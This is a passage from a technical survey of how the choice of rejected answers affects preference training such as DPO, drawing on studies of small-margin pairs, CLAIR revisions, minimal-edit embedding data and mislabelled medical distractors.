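At the other extreme, the two responses in a pair are about equally good. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by the difference between the ratings language models gave the two responses. They call this difference a margin, but it is an estimate of the quality gap and is not based on a reward model's scores. The margin was below one point in about half the pairs.

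One study trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three groups, which differed in the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The wider the gap, the better the trained model did against a standard opponent. Narrow gaps led to slower progress and smaller reward margins.

Wrong labels may account for part of this. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If one response is truly half a point better, the ratings put the two in the wrong order 36% of the time, compared with 2% if it is three points better.

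Pang and colleagues still found a use for the close pairs. They applied DPO to the other pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then had the model imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but the score on Arena-Hard, a test with harder prompts, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Extending imitation to the closest half of the pairs lowered the AlpacaEval figure to 3.8%, about where the model had been before any preference training.

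Close pairs probably do little harm in imitation training because it doesn't use the rejected response. If two answers are equally good, copying either does no harm, whereas DPO trains the model to favor whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

### Changing as little as possible

A wrong answer can be worded almost the same as the right one and still be much worse. For example, replacing "thiamine" with "niacin" changes one word but makes the answer false. Such minimal-edit pairs should differ widely in quality while giving few cues about the generator.

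An early method of this kind for preference data was CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), which Karel D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2024. A stronger model makes small improvements to a weaker model's response. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one, so the pair differs mainly in what needed fixing. Unlike error injection, which damages a correct answer, CLAIR uses mistakes that a model made on its own. Only the chosen responses contain the stronger model's wording, so a faint cue still distinguishes them from the rejected ones.

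Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, go further by making the wrong answer closer in wording to the original text than the right answer is. They want embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts, to place statements close together when the same person would endorse them. GPT-4o rewrote people's real opinions in two ways. One version kept the wording and reversed the view, for example by changing "legal" to "illegal", and the other kept the view and changed the wording.

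Four existing embedding models placed the rewritten statement with the same view closer to the original in only 6% to 48% of 875 cases, where guessing would give 50%. The same models had correctly predicted people's real votes on statements 58% to 65% of the time. People who agree often use similar words, so a model that matched words had appeared to measure agreement. Training on the rewritten statements improved predictions of real preferences across 11 datasets.

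Blair and colleagues also prove why this should help. Split a model's margin into a part that depends on the view and a part that depends on the wording:

margin = view part + λ × wording part

If the wording on average favours the wrong statement, whatever the views, every λ from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower Bradley–Terry loss than the λ = 1 of an ordinary embedding. The thiamine and niacin answers, by contrast, differ by only one word, so their wording neither helps the model choose the right answer nor discourages it from relying on wording. A dataset of only reversed cues could create a new shortcut, because a model could lower its loss by always preferring unfamiliar wording.

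When the wrong answer is a minimal edit of the chosen response, the two are so similar that DPO training can make both less likely. The chosen response can also become less likely with other kinds of pairs. Cai and colleagues followed 512 fixed pairs for each of three sources of failures, and by the end of training the chosen response had become less likely in 87% to 95% of them.

### Close answers are more often right

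Every method that looks for closer wrong answers will eventually produce some that are correct. While curating distractors for 5,000 medical questions, Guo and colleagues had a language model check each candidate against the key. It found 652 candidates, from 222 questions (4.4%), that meant the same as the key, and only four of these had identical wording. The pairs included vitamin B1 and thiamine, as well as giant cell arteritis and temporal arteritis, two names for the same inflammation of the arteries.

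The true number of correct distractors is probably higher. The checking model was instructed to report only answers identical in meaning to the correct answer, so it would not flag a less specific answer, such as "a lack of a B vitamin", or a different diagnosis that fits the patient equally well.

As in adversarial filtering, selecting distractors that tempt a model raises the share that are actually correct. Suppose 4 of every 100 candidate distractors are correct answers mislabelled as wrong. A capable model has a 50% chance of picking each of these and a 5% chance of picking each of the 96 wrong ones. If the developer keeps only the candidates that the model picks, about 2 correct and 5 wrong ones remain. Selection alone has raised the share of mislabelled negatives from 4% to 29%.

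In this kind of training, if the check misses that a supposedly wrong answer is equivalent to the correct one, a model that reasons correctly and picks "vitamin B1" gets no reward. In DPO, the same mistake trains the model to be less likely to give a correct answer. How close a wrong answer can be to the correct one therefore depends on how reliably the check can tell them apart. A program that fails a sound test is reliably wrong even if it is very close to a correct one, but two chat responses with nearly equal ratings may have no correct ranking.

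### Why the results differ

No experiment has compared these methods on the same questions with the same wrong answers, so any reconciliation is an inference. The results do partly agree. Gibberish added little in Cai and colleagues' experiments, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments, distractors that a model never picked harmed it. Both findings suggest that a wrong answer should be related to the task. The results conflict on whether it should also be one that the student itself would give.

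The training method is one likely reason. In multiple-choice training, a distractor is part of the question, and the loss doesn't make its text less likely. The distractor only determines which of the model's own attempts earn a reward, so a tempting one exposes bad reasoning with little downside. DPO makes the rejected text itself less likely, including the parts that were right. The closer that text is to what the student normally writes, the more of the student's good writing DPO risks making less likely too.

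The source of the chosen answers probably also matters. In multiple-choice training, the model's successes and failures both come from the model, so its style doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For the student models in the programming work, the chosen answers were always GPT-4o's solutions. Pairing those with a student's own failures makes the student's style a sign of a wrong answer, even where the style is harmless. *More is Less* found that this arrangement was bad for safety training and that pairs with the model's own responses on both sides were the best. A smaller model's failures also differ in style from GPT-4o's solutions, but training a student away from a style it rarely uses should harm it less.

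If this is right, the programming results show that a model's own errors work badly when paired with another model's correct answers, not that they are poor training data. One could test this explanation by running DPO on the same problems with four sets of pairs, taking the chosen programs from either GPT-4o or the student and the rejected ones from either the student or a smaller model. If the explanation holds, the student's failures should work much better when paired with its own successes than with GPT-4o's.
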